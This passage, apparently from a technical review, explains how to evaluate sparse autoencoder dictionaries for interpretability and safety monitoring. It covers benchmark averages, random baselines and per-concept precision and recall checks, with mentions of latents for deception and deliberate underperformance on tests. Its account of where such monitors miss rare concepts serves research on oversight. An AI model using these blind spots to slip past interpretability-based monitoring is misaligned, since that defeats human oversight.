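Many safety topics are common enough in ordinary text to have latents in a large dictionary. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, biological weapons and backdoors in code. But they caution that knowing about lies is different from lying, and a latent that responds to stories about deception may not be active when the model itself deceives a user.

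A dictionary is most likely to miss narrow concepts and concepts about how AI systems behave. Examples might include a particular toxin, a new way of disguising a harmful request, or a model deliberately doing badly on a test. An assessor can estimate how often such a concept occurs in a sample of the dictionary's training text and compare that frequency with one divided by the number of working latents.

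Changing the training data can move a concept above the cutoff. Suppose a concept occurs on 1 token in 100 million in general text and on 1 in 10,000 in a specialised collection. If the collection makes up 1% of the training data, the concept's overall frequency rises to about 1 in a million. A dictionary with 12 million working latents would probably then have a latent for the concept, but one with 73,728 probably wouldn't. For the smaller dictionary, the collection would have to make up about 14% of the data, and other concepts would lose latents as a result.

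*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) goes further by fine-tuning SAEs entirely on data from one domain, and fine-tuning on chat data follows the same idea. Within a domain, ordinary training still favours the most frequent concepts, so the paper also replaces the average loss with a tilted one:

tilted loss = (1/t) × ln(average of e^(t × loss))

A larger t gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. Reducing that one example's loss to 1 lowers the average loss only from 1.04 to 1, but with t = 2 it lowers the tilted loss from 2.71 to 1. According to *Decoding Dark Matter*, training on the tilted loss improves recall on rare concepts, while ordinary fine-tuning gives more precise latents and finer control. A monitoring team would probably give up some precision and control for better recall, but someone who wants to edit a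 model's behaviour might not.

Choosing the data requires knowing which domain matters and having enough varied examples from it. Repeating a few known cases is unlikely to be enough, because extra passes over the same activations did little to improve reconstruction. Choosing the data also cannot help with a problem that nobody has thought to collect examples of.

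## Whether benchmark averages beat a random dictionary

Reconstruction, sparsity and similarity summaries involve no named concepts. Benchmark suites also test whether latents detect, explain or control things that people can name. But the published scores are still averages over dozens of concepts or a sample of latents, and partly random dictionaries come close to fully trained ones on several of these scores.

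### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench, now the standard suite, because better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably make dictionaries more useful. They applied it to more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs. Besides loss recovered, it has seven scores:

| Score | What the tester does | What the score averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Fits a probe to the one, two or five latents that best separate examples of a concept from other text | 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, on professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics |
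| Absorption | Measures how far other latents have taken over "starts with this letter" from the main latents | Words in the model's vocabulary |
| Automated interpretability | Has a language model describe a latent and predict from the description when it is active | 1,000 latents chosen at random |
| RAVEL | Copies latent strengths from one name to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris, to change one fact and keep the others | Three attributes each of cities and Nobel laureates |
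| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Sets latents to zero to stop a biased classifier from using, for example, gender to predict profession | Two datasets |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Sets one class's latents to zero and compares the damage to that class's probe with the damage to other probes | Two datasets |
| Unlearning | Gives latents for dangerous biology negative strengths and measures the loss of knowledge | One set of biology questions, with general questions as a control |

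Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging these scores into one number, because users need different things and the scores differ in scale and noise. They also acknowledge that the tests that use labelled concepts examine only a fraction of each dictionary's latents. Most of these concepts are common, such as professions and languages, so a good average is weak evidence that the dictionary captures a rare safety concept.

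### How a language model grades a latent

Automated interpretability is the only one of these scores that needs no list of concepts. The tester collects text on which a latent is active and has a language model describe what the examples have in common, such as "citations of court cases". The tester then gives the model this description and new, unlabelled passages, and the model predicts which passages activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions.

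SAEBench uses 14 passages per latent, four that activate it and ten random ones. A judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about ten times in 14, or 71%, so an average of 0.80 is only about nine percentage points above that baseline. Other studies either use equal numbers of active and inactive passages, which puts guessing at 50%, or measure the rank correlation between predicted and actual activation strengths. Their scores are not comparable with those from SAEBench.

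The score measures how well a description fits a latent, which is different from how well the latent detects the concept described. A language model would probably describe the general latent in the absorption example as "harmful requests", although the latent misses requests about poison. Ten random passages would almost never include such a request, so the latent could get a perfect score despite missing them.

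Latents can also get good descriptions when the model has learned nothing, as in the copy of GPT-2 with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the real models.

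### Weighting latents by how often they are active

Averaging over randomly chosen latents gives each latent the same weight, although some are active thousands of times as often as others. In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which most of a dictionary's latents respond to specific pairs of words and are easy to describe, while a small group of unintelligible latents does all the reconstruction. The average would be excellent, but someone reading the latents active on a typical token would understand little.

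They recommend also reporting an average weighted by frequency. If latent i has interpretability score sᵢ and is active on a share fᵢ of tokens, then

weighted score = (f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₘsₘ) / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The denominator equals L0. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents. Of these, 9,900 are each active on 1 token in 10,000 and score 0.90, and the other 100 are each active on 20% of tokens and score 0.30. The plain average is 0.894. The weighted average is

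(9,900 × 0.0001 × 0.90 + 100 × 0.2 × 0.30) / (0.99 + 20) = 0.33

About 21 latents are active on a typical token, and 20 of them are poorly explained.

Smith and colleagues saw a milder version of this in dictionaries of 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Plain averages showed no clear pattern across designs. Weighted averages fell as L0 rose for nearly all designs, and more frequent latents tended to score lower at every sparsity level. Changing the JumpReLU penalty removed most of the very frequent latents and usually raised the weighted score, but made reconstruction slightly worse. The researchers were unsure whether this was an improvement, because the frequent latents might represent something real that nobody yet understands, or might have split into several equally obscure ones.

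The weighted average is even less informative about a rare safety concept than the plain average, because each rare latent in the example gets only about 1/210,000 of the weight, compared with 1/10,000 in the plain average.

### Dictionaries with random parts

To find out how much learning a good score requires, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries in which some parts had to stay at or near random values. They used three baselines:

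- In the *Frozen Decoder*, the decoder directions are random and never change. Only the encoder and offsets learn.
- In the *Soft-Frozen Decoder*, the directions start at random and can move a little. After each training step, the program pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting value has fallen below 0.8.
- In the *Frozen Encoder*, the encoder weights are random and never change. The latents learn only their thresholds and decoder directions.

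They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, with the same data order and settings. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for two layers of Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 for one layer of Llama 3 8B. The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK dictionaries of Gemma's layer 12, with an L0 of 160. "Editing" is the RAVEL score.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
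|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On interpretability, the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained dictionary scored 0.90, with 200 latents sampled from each. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained dictionaries. They cite baseline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The 0.87 is slightly lower than the 0.88 reported above.

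The probing and editing figures compare the trained dictionary with the best baseline for each score, but no single baseline does well on both. The Frozen Decoder comes close to the trained dictionary on probing but is much worse at editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder does the reverse. Across both models and two SAE designs, the fully trained dictionary was significantly better than a baseline in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per dictionary, the tests probably missed some real differences. The gap was wider in layer 19 of Gemma, where the trained BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.81 on single-latent probing and the best baseline scored 0.76.

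Some of the near-ties in editing provide little information about either dictionary. Half of the RAVEL score measures whether an edit leaves other attributes unchanged, so an edit that changes nothing can score up to 0.5. In layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, even the fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51–0.53. One baseline for Llama had an explained variance of zero and probes no better than guessing, yet its editing score was 0.485. The layer 12 result is more informative because 0.73 is well above 0.5.

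### How random the baselines really are

One objection is that the baselines still learn a great deal. In both decoder baselines, the encoder trains freely and determines when each latent is active. Probing and automated interpretability depend only on latent activity, so both scores measure the part of these baselines that is fully trained.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder can also learn useful directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the random starting directions, and so lying within the decoder's permitted range, is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. A latent therefore can't reach the feature exactly, but it can still match it partially. Suppose a latent starts in direction **d**, at right angles to a feature **f**. Training can move it to 0.8**d** + 0.6**f**, which is within the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with the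 feature. The best match by chance in a dictionary of this size would be about 0.09. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the single-latent probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

The Frozen Encoder comes closest to a test of random detectors, and it does worse. Its single-latent probing score of 0.64 is about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues obtained by probing individual entries of Gemma's activations without a dictionary. Only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. Some detection ability comes just from having many latents, because among tens of thousands of random directions a few will correlate with almost any broad concept.

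The experiment therefore shows that a dictionary can score well without having decoder directions that closely match the model's features, but it does not show that training a dictionary is useless. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their result as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general. They also found that after 5% of training, most of a JumpReLU SAE's decoder directions were still near their random starting points, but its explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. They tentatively suggest that the encoder learns to pick useful combinations from an almost random set of directions.

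They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three baselines under the same conditions and compare the results score by score. For dictionaries of this size, each baseline takes about 12 hours on one GPU.

### Completely random and shuffled dictionaries

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested a random dictionary whose only learned parameter was a single threshold, set to give the right L0. It did clearly worse than the Gemma Scope dictionary it imitated. Probing accuracy with five latents fell from 0.858 to 0.744, interpretability from 0.790 to 0.694 and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.291. SCR and TPP fell to about zero. The trained dictionary therefore beats a fully random one on benchmark averages, but a reader who saw only the 0.744 might think the random dictionary was mediocre rather than meaningless. The interpretability score of 0.694 is about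 what a judge would get by always answering "inactive".

Chanin also shuffled the real dictionary's decoder directions, so that each latent had another latent's direction. Probing and interpretability scores did not change, because neither uses the decoder, but the RAVEL score fell to 0.290. A team that wants to edit a model's behaviour therefore cannot rely on high probing or interpretability scores.

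### The smallest difference worth believing

Benchmark scores also vary between runs of the same test on the same dictionary, because the test involves random choices such as which examples or latents to use. Chanin ran each test five times on a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 latents and calculated how much two single-run scores must differ for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. With only five runs to estimate the noise, the threshold is 3.93 times the standard deviation between runs.

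| Score | Average | Smallest trustworthy difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The sae-probes score is a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the probes' settings by cross-validation. It is much less noisy than the original. On the original score, the 0.03 gap between the trained dictionary and the Frozen Decoder is too small to establish with a single run of each. This equally weakens the claim that training helps and the claim that the two are equal.

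These thresholds also show how easily an average can hide one missing concept. Suppose a dictionary with average performance loses one of the 113 concepts in sae-probes completely, so that accuracy on that task falls from 0.763 to 0.5. The average falls by

(0.763 − 0.5) / 113 = 0.0023

which is less than the trustworthy difference of 0.004. In the original test with 35 tasks, each lost concept lowers the average by about 0.006, so five could disappear before the fall reached 0.035. Averaging over many runs would make the fall detectable, but only the separate results for each task would reveal which concept was missing.

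### Scores that reward worse dictionaries

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked for this in two ways, and SCR and TPP failed both.

The simpler check was whether scores improve during training. Four SAEs trained on up to 1.5 billion tokens steadily improved in reconstruction, probing and interpretability. But SCR and TPP scores got worse as training continued when the tester set 500 latents to zero. For the two BatchTopK dictionaries, SCR also got worse when the tester set the usual ten to zero.

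For the other check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data with known features, then compared their ranking on each benchmark with their ranking by how closely the decoder directions matched the true features. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. For probing with 16 latents, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the type of concept. For TPP with ten latents, it was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, so better dictionaries tended to score lower at that setting. Even with ten latents, a perfect dictionary of true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Automated interpretability and RAVEL could not be tested this way because both need real language.

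Probing has a different weakness. It reaches its ceiling early, so an SAE can score almost perfectly even when its directions match the true features rather poorly. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while the average similarity between its directions and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

This may help explain why the dictionaries that Ghosh and colleagues trained on little data detected concepts about as well as those trained on far more, even though the two sets shared few latents. TPP scores also barely changed, and absorption was often lower with less data. The researchers infer that SAEs can often be trained well on far less data, but the scores may be too coarse to show the differences.

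### What averages are good for

Averages are most useful for finding dictionaries that have plainly failed. For example, the reconstruction and probing scores both revealed the failure of the Llama baseline with an explained variance of zero, which would not have been apparent from its editing score. Developers can also use averages to check whether training is still making progress. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that many scores reach most of their final value by 50 million tokens, and they warn that small later gains may still matter.

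Benchmark averages can also distinguish between very different designs. Chanin compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries at two sparsity levels and found that reconstruction error varied 14 times as much between dictionaries as it did randomly between checkpoints. The ratio was 5–7 for sae-probes and 1.8 for automated interpretability. The scores also tended to rank these dictionaries in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.44.

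Agreement between rankings almost disappeared when the dictionaries were similar, with an average correlation of 0.08 for four variants of the Matryoshka design. Chanin trained each variant three times and found that only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four of the seven were basic statistics, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that were not dead. The other three were RAVEL and two settings of sae-probes. On nine scores, including single-latent sparse probing, a different variant came first in each round of training.

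A safety team choosing among public dictionaries can therefore use reconstruction and sae-probes to discard the clearly poor ones. A lead of one or two hundredths on a benchmark is a bad reason to prefer one of the remaining dictionaries, because another may well have a better latent for the concept the team needs.

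## How to check a single concept

To find out whether a dictionary has a usable latent for a concept, a team has to test its latents on labelled examples. The team defines the concept, collects inputs that contain it and similar inputs that don't, chooses latents using part of this data, and measures precision and recall on the rest. Most mistakes in this procedure make a latent look better than it is.

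### Defining the concept and collecting examples

The definition should be precise enough that two people would label the same input the same way. For "harmful request", they need to know whether a novelist's question about poisons counts, and whether the label applies to a message or a whole conversation. A latent has a separate activation on each token, so the team also needs a rule for combining these values, such as flagging a message if the activation exceeds a threshold on any token.

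The definition also has to suit the model. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained over 500 SAEs on each of two small language models, one of chess games and one of Othello games. The models had seen only lists of moves, but linear probes could read the state of the board from their activations. For chess, the probes worked when pieces were labelled by whether they belonged to the player about to move, but failed when they were labelled white or black. Someone using only colour labels might have concluded that the model did not keep track of the pieces.

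The positives should include several kinds of case, because absorption can make a general latent miss one kind entirely. Harmful requests, for example, might vary in topic, language and degree of disguise. The negatives should include hard cases, such as a news report about a poisoning or a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. If the negatives were only random web text, a latent that responds to any mention of poison would pass the test.

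Shortcuts can be hard to foresee. In the board-game study, a dictionary for the first layer, where activations contain very little information about the board, had an F1 of 0.01 at reconstructing the positions of chess pieces. When the test also counted pieces still on their starting squares, the F1 rose to 0.52. Most pieces have not moved early in a game, so a token's place in the text was enough to guess much of the board.

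One remedy is to match positives and negatives on everything else that might explain the result. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. One latent seemed to detect bright events with little noise. Its AUROC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, was 0.91. After the researchers matched the two groups on five other properties, including the number of light pulses and their total charge, the AUROC fell to 0.79. The latent still passed their test, but many other candidates failed. For text, the obvious properties to match are length, topic, language and format.

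A language model can write more positive examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a model 15 passages that activated a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the latent. Of the latents they tested in a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, but 82 of these activated on at most half of the new passages. Human raters judged 79% of the new passages that did not activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real examples, so poor writing does not explain the misses.

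This method probably overstates recall for a concept, because the new passages imitate cases that the latent already catches. If a latent for harmful requests is never active on requests about poison, the examples given to the language model will include no such requests, and it is unlikely to write any. The study also left out about 79% of the latents it sampled from that dictionary, many of them because they were active too rarely to yield 15 examples in 2 million tokens.

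### Choosing on one split and reporting on another

Among tens of thousands of latents, some will fit a small set of examples by luck. Suppose 1,000 latents are each active somewhere in about half of all messages, for reasons unrelated to the concept. In a set of 10 positives and 10 negatives, each has about a 0.3% chance of being active on at least eight of the positives and at most two of the negatives. About three will therefore look like good detectors, but they will do no better than chance on new messages.

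The team should therefore choose the latents, the threshold and the rule for combining tokens on one part of the data, and then measure performance once on another. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues divided a million events into five sets, for training the SAE, checking its reconstruction, finding candidates, testing them, and testing their effect on the model's output. Near-copies, such as requests written from the same template, should go in the same set, because otherwise the test partly measures memorization.

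Precision and recall should be reported separately, and for each kind of positive. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) points out that an F1 of 0.8 guarantees only that both are at least 0.67. F1 can also be high for a useless latent when the concept is common in the test set. If 60% of the inputs are positives, a latent that is always active has an F1 of 0.75.

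Precision depends on how common the concept is. A latent that catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones has a precision of 99% on a test set with equal numbers of each. In real traffic with one harmful request per thousand, its precision is only 8%. *Beyond SAEs* handles this imbalance in its image tests by keeping all available negatives and reporting the area under the precision–recall curve. That area summarises precision across all thresholds, so a monitoring team would still need the precision at its own threshold.

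### What a mean coverage score hides

When there are many concepts to test, the coverage score combines the results. In the board-game study, Karvonen and colleagues counted a latent as active when its strength exceeded a fraction t of its maximum, and tried values of t from 0 to 0.9. For each property of the board, they found the highest F1 that any latent reached. If there are G properties and F*₁ to F*_G are these highest scores, then

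coverage = (F*₁ + F*₂ + … + F*_G) / G

A score of 1 means that every property has a latent that detects it perfectly. The formula uses the same F1 to select each latent and to score it, so it needs either a lot of data or a separate test set.

The best coverage for the positions of individual pieces was 0.48 in chess and 0.52 in Othello, while linear probes scored 0.98 and 0.99. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents had better coverage than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on the usual summaries, loss recovered and L0.

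The researchers also tested 14 kinds of strategic property in chess. The best SAE scores average 0.70, but they range from 0.33 to 1.00. The table shows some of them, alongside a baseline from a chess model with random weights.

| Property | Linear probe | Best latent | Linear probe, random model | Best latent, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
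| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

An average of 0.70 would not help someone who needed to detect pins. Even the individual scores are hard to interpret without the baseline from the random model. The latent for having a queen scores 0.96, but a latent from the random model scores 0.93, so most of this score requires nothing that the model learned about chess. The best latent for being able to give check is barely better than its random counterpart, although the probe shows that the trained model does represent the property. The low scores for forks and pins are harder to attribute to the dictionary, because the linear probes also performed poorly.

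### Matching a concept to one latent or to several

Checking a concept against a single latent can underestimate how well a dictionary represents it. In the best chess dictionary, latents often stood for combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3, so they had high precision but low recall for each piece. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also predicted that a piece was on a square if any latent with at least 95% precision for it was active. This raised the best F1 for chess piece positions from 0.48 to 0.85. The same method lowered the score for detecting when a player could give check from 0.54 to 0.27, because few latents were precise enough.

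*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, by Klotz and colleagues, gives a more flexible method for choosing a group, called fully-binary matching pursuit. It treats each latent as either on or off for each input and works as follows:

1. Start with an empty group and a list of all the positives.
2. Find the latent that best matches the positives still on the list. The recommended measure is F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, since other latents can make up for low recall.
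3. Work out the F1 that the group would have with this latent added, counting an input as flagged if any latent in the group is active. If F1 would not improve, stop and leave the latent out.
4. Otherwise, add the latent, cross off the positives it catches, and return to step 2, up to a maximum group size.

Suppose a test set has 50 harmful requests among 1,000, and four latents are active as follows, each flagging different harmless requests:

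| Latent | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 25, all also caught by latent 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 12, none caught by latent 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3, none caught by the others | 9 |

The method picks latent 1 first, with an F1 of 0.67. Latent 2 catches none of the 20 harmful requests that latent 1 misses, and latent 3 catches 12, so the method adds latent 3 and F1 rises to 0.82. Adding latent 4 would lower F1 to 0.78, so the method stops. Choosing the two latents with the best individual F1 would have paired latent 1 with latent 2, which would have added only false alarms.

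Klotz and colleagues tested this on SAEs for two vision models, using bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes and everyday scenes with labelled objects. Groups of up to three latents consistently matched the labels better than single latents. When groups could contain up to 20 latents, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer. They suggest that an attribute needing more than ten has probably not been learned properly, and large groups are also hard to interpret.

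Larger dictionaries also have more chances of a lucky match. An untrained dictionary with random weights matched the labels better as its size increased from 128 to 4,096 latents. The researchers therefore subtract the untrained dictionary's score from the trained one's at each size. The random chess model is a different baseline, in which the SAE was trained but the model was not. A team can calculate both baselines for a single concept.

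The procedure always returns a best match, even when the dictionary has nothing suitable, as happened with the rare "purple underparts". For "orange upperparts", most of the images that activated the group of latents most strongly showed birds with orange underparts, so the latents seemed to detect the colour but not its location. Inspecting the images can also reveal faulty labels. Some birds with visibly striped breasts lacked the "striped" label, and a test would wrongly count them as false alarms.

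### Changing one thing at a time

A latent can match the labels because it detects something that usually accompanies the concept. One latent matched to "sports ball" had only tennis scenes among its top images, including one with no visible ball. To expose such errors, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For example, they changed a bird's breast from plain to spotted, or removed an umbrella from a street scene. They checked the results with a classifier and by hand, which gave 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scene images.

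For each pair, the matched group scores +1 if it switches on after the edit, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it stays the same. The final score is the average for attributes the edit added minus the average for attributes it removed. Untrained dictionaries scored close to zero.

Larger dictionaries sometimes matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK SAEs trained on bird images with the vision model CLIP, the matching score rose up to 2,048 latents, but the response score peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, three of the four designs also responded worse at large sizes, despite matching the labels well. The extra latents apparently reflected correlations that did not hold under controlled edits.

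These dictionaries had at most 4,096 latents, and some of the larger ones for birds seemed to overfit. The decline was also milder with the other vision model, DINOv2, so the best size for a language model may be quite different. The edits also changed the state of groups matched to attributes that should have stayed the same, in about 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but 21% is substantial, though some of the changes may come from imperfect edits.

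The same test is easier with text. "How do I get into my locked car?" and "How do I get into my neighbour's locked car?" share almost every word, and a latent for harmful requests should be active on only the second. A tester can also keep the harmful intent and change the topic to see whether the latent stays active.

### Comparing four detectors

When a latent performs badly, the team needs to know whether the model, the dictionary or the choice of latent is responsible. Comparing four detectors on the same test set can help locate the problem: a dense probe on the original activations, a new dense probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions, a sparse probe on a few latents (for example five), and the best single latent. The following table gives invented F1 scores for three concepts.

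| Detector | Concept lost in reconstruction | Concept spread over many latents | Concept divided among a few latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense probe on activations | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Dense probe on reconstructions | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Sparse probe on five latents | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Best latent | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

If even the dense probe on activations does badly, the concept may not be linearly readable at that layer, or the labels may be poor. The model may still have the concept. At the last layer of the neutrino model, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found no valid latent for an event's depth in the detector, but a dictionary for layer 2 had one with an AUROC of 0.99.

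If a probe performs much worse on reconstructions than on activations, the dictionary has discarded information about the concept. That information is in the reconstruction error, so no choice of latents is likely to recover all of it. A small drop in performance does not show that the concept has its own latent, since the probe may combine hundreds of latents or rely on something correlated with the concept.

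If a probe on the reconstructions does well but five latents do badly, the dictionary has kept the information but not concentrated it in a few latents. The neutrino dictionary reproduced 99.4% of the variance, and a dense probe on the activations could predict the size of the model's error with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the tests for predicting it. Such a dictionary may still be useful to someone willing to read many latents. Latents can also score higher than the reconstructions, because each latent has a threshold and can separate cases that a linear probe on the reconstruction cannot. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), Cao, Hindupur and Ba detected illegal Othello moves without labels, from the size of the jump in activations between moves, with an AUROC of about 0.68 using raw activations and 0.75 using the latents of the best of eight SAE designs.

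A gap between the sparse probe and the best latent suggests that the concept is split or that more specific latents have absorbed part of it. The extra latents may also help by cancelling the main latent's false positives. Checking the signs of the probe's weights and the cases that each latent adds usually distinguishes these explanations.

None of the four detectors shows that the model uses the concept. Removing the latent for bright, clean events increased the neutrino model's error in direction by 0.034 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated latents did. Replacing the whole activation with its average changed the predicted direction by 56 degrees. A second output, trained to estimate the model's uncertainty from the same activations, did depend on the latent.

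### How many examples are enough

Suppose a latent catches every one of n independent positives. If its true recall were r, the probability of this would be rⁿ. To support a recall of at least 95% at 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5% when r is 0.95:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The team needs 59 positives with no misses. The same calculation gives 299 for a recall of 99%. Each miss raises the number required:

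| Recall to support | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These are minimums, and a good latent can easily fail. A latent with a true recall of 99% has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 positives, so a team would be wise to collect more positives and decide beforehand how many misses to allow.

The numbers apply to each kind of positive separately. If 59 positives cover five kinds, there are about 12 of each, and catching all 12 supports a recall of only 78% for that kind. The numbers also assume that the positives are independent, and 59 rewordings of one request provide little more evidence than the original. Trying many latents on the test set also undermines the calculation, because among ten unrelated latents with a true recall of 95%, there is about a 39% chance that at least one catches all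 59.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Flagging none of 299 harmless messages supports a false-alarm rate below 1%, but a service that handles a million messages a day could still have up to 10,000 false alarms. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 harmless messages without a false alarm. Harmless messages are usually easy to collect, so the number of positive examples tends to limit the check.

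### Are these the model's own concepts?

All these tests use concepts that people chose. A model might use different concepts, and a dictionary that described the model faithfully would then score badly. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their scores depend on researchers' preconceptions. The concern is realistic, because the chess model represents pieces more as "mine" and "yours" than as "white" and "black".

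Makelov and colleagues checked that a set of human concepts could describe the model's activations before using those concepts to judge the dictionary. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the name of the recipient, the repeated name, and the order in which the names first appear. For each value of an attribute, such as "the recipient is Mary", they took the average activation over sentences with that value and subtracted the average over all sentences. The resulting vectors form a supervised dictionary, in which every entry has a known meaning.

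An activation was then approximately the overall average plus three of these vectors. GPT-2 still performed the task well when these approximations replaced its activations. To change the recipient from Mary to another name, the researchers subtracted one vector and added another. More than 80% of the time, the model then made the same prediction as when they inserted activations from a sentence with the other name. The three attributes therefore capture most of the information the model uses for this task, and a dictionary that cannot represent them is missing that information.

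SAEs did worse. One test ignored what the latents meant, to avoid penalising SAEs for using different concepts. For each sentence, an algorithm looked for a few latents to add or remove to bring the activation closer to that of the altered sentence. With SAEs trained on ordinary text, it often had to change 32 or more latents to get a clear effect. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned these SAEs thoroughly, so better ones might need fewer changes.

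They also found a case in which SAEs missed a concept that the model used. In one part of GPT-2, the recipient's name and the repeated name had about equal influence on the output. Across a wide range of training settings, SAEs learned clear latents for many recipients but few repeated names. The vectors for recipients were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, SAEs trained on the altered activations learned latents for more of the repeated names. A concept with longer vectors can therefore keep an SAE from learning one with shorter vectors, even when both affect the output equally.

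This approach requires a task that a few attributes can describe completely, and it is hard to see which short list of attributes would do that for deception. Makelov and colleagues also relied on earlier research into how GPT-2 performs their task. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu et al., 2024) automated the search for the relevant parts of the model and extended the method to Gemma 2 2B. On a task of continuing repeated patterns of names, over 80% of edits made with the supervised dictionary were correct. With public Gemma Scope dictionaries and 16 changed latents, the figure was 40–50% in the parts of the model where edits had the clearest effect.

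The objection is weaker when the purpose is monitoring. A team that monitors for harmful requests needs to detect them whether or not the model groups them together. If no latent or small group of latents detects them, the dictionary is unsuitable for that job, even if it describes the model perfectly.

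## How dictionaries do on safety tasks

Researchers have tried dictionaries on several tasks where the concept is already known, such as recognising harmful requests, finding personal data and steering a model towards a topic. For detection, a linear probe on the original activations usually did at least as well as a dictionary. For changing a model's behaviour, prompting and fine-tuning usually did better. Dictionaries did best in a few cases, but average scores for reconstruction, sparsity or interpretability seldom predicted which ones.

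### Detecting harmful intent

In their 2025 research update, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The researchers expected dictionaries to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A dense probe may learn accidental patterns in its training data, but a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should learn fewer of them.

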